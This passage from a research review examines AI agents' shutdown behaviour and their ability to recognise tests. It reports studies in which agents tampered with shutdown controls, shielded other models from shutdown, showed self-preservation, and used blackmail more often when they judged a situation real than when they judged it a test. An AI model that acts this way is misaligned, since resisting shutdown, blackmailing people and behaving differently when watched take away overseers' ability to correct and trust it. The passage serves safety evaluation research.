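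In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents ordinary office work with a permitted way to finish it. In two of the seven tasks, the forbidden shortcut was to tamper with shutdown controls, for instance to save a training run from a cost limit. Ten models took a shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 trials across the seven tasks, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. In deployment, a broken tool could therefore lead to more shortcuts than a prompt that stresses the importance of success. However, these figures cover all the shortcuts, not only those that involved shutdown.

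Adding other models to the environment may also change the result. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they had information that other models were present. A developer who tests each agent alone would not see this behavior.

### When the model recognises the test

The change from testing to deployment is a change of setting, and language models can often detect it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each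 of the three closed families did best. On a different collection of transcripts, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts.

These scores put a floor under one of the distances that matter for shutdown. Let $D$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each transcript in testing and in real use. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to 1, when they don't overlap. A recognition score of $A$ is possible only if

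$$A \le \tfrac{1}{2} + D - \tfrac{1}{2}D^2 .$$

A score of 0.89 requires $D$ to be at least 0.53, and a score of 0.76 requires it to be at least 0.31. The corrected bound for a change of starting states also uses $D$, so if these transcripts were the starting states, that bound would allow the shutdown probability to fall by at least 53 percentage points.

Developers could benefit from tests that resemble deployment more closely. Much of the difference between the evaluations and the real-use transcripts in this collection may come from subject matter, since the evaluations tend to be short questions and the agent transcripts from real use tend to involve coding. The measurement is also biased, as Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts came from which model had written the transcript.

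Li and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which a linear classifier could also tell tests from deployment by the activations inside Llama-3.3-70B. This result doesn't measure the distance between the embeddings in the units that the theorem for fixed policies requires, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that such classifiers may detect the prompt's format instead. But if test and deployment inputs do lie far apart inside a model, no guarantee for small perturbations covers the change from one to the other, however reliably the model shuts down in either setting.

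The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. In SurvAIval, by contrast, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B called almost every episode a probable test in their reasoning and still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of them, respectively. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent.

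A model's written remarks about being tested may not drive its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Changing the internal activations associated with test awareness shifted safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method is promising for developers, who have access to the activations, but outside evaluators often lack that access. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote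 that it was being tested.

A shutdown request can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 before the shutdown exchange and 0.79 with it. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 even before the request. These two judges were not the models under test, and they tend to suspect a test even when there is none. They gave genuine deployment transcripts in a separate collection an average of 0.81.

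Judges found requests less test-like when they came later in a SWE-chat session, with scores averaging 0.74 near the end and 0.85 near the beginning. By the later requests, the judges had seen more of the developer's real work, so long recorded sessions with a late request may be the hardest shutdown tests to recognise.
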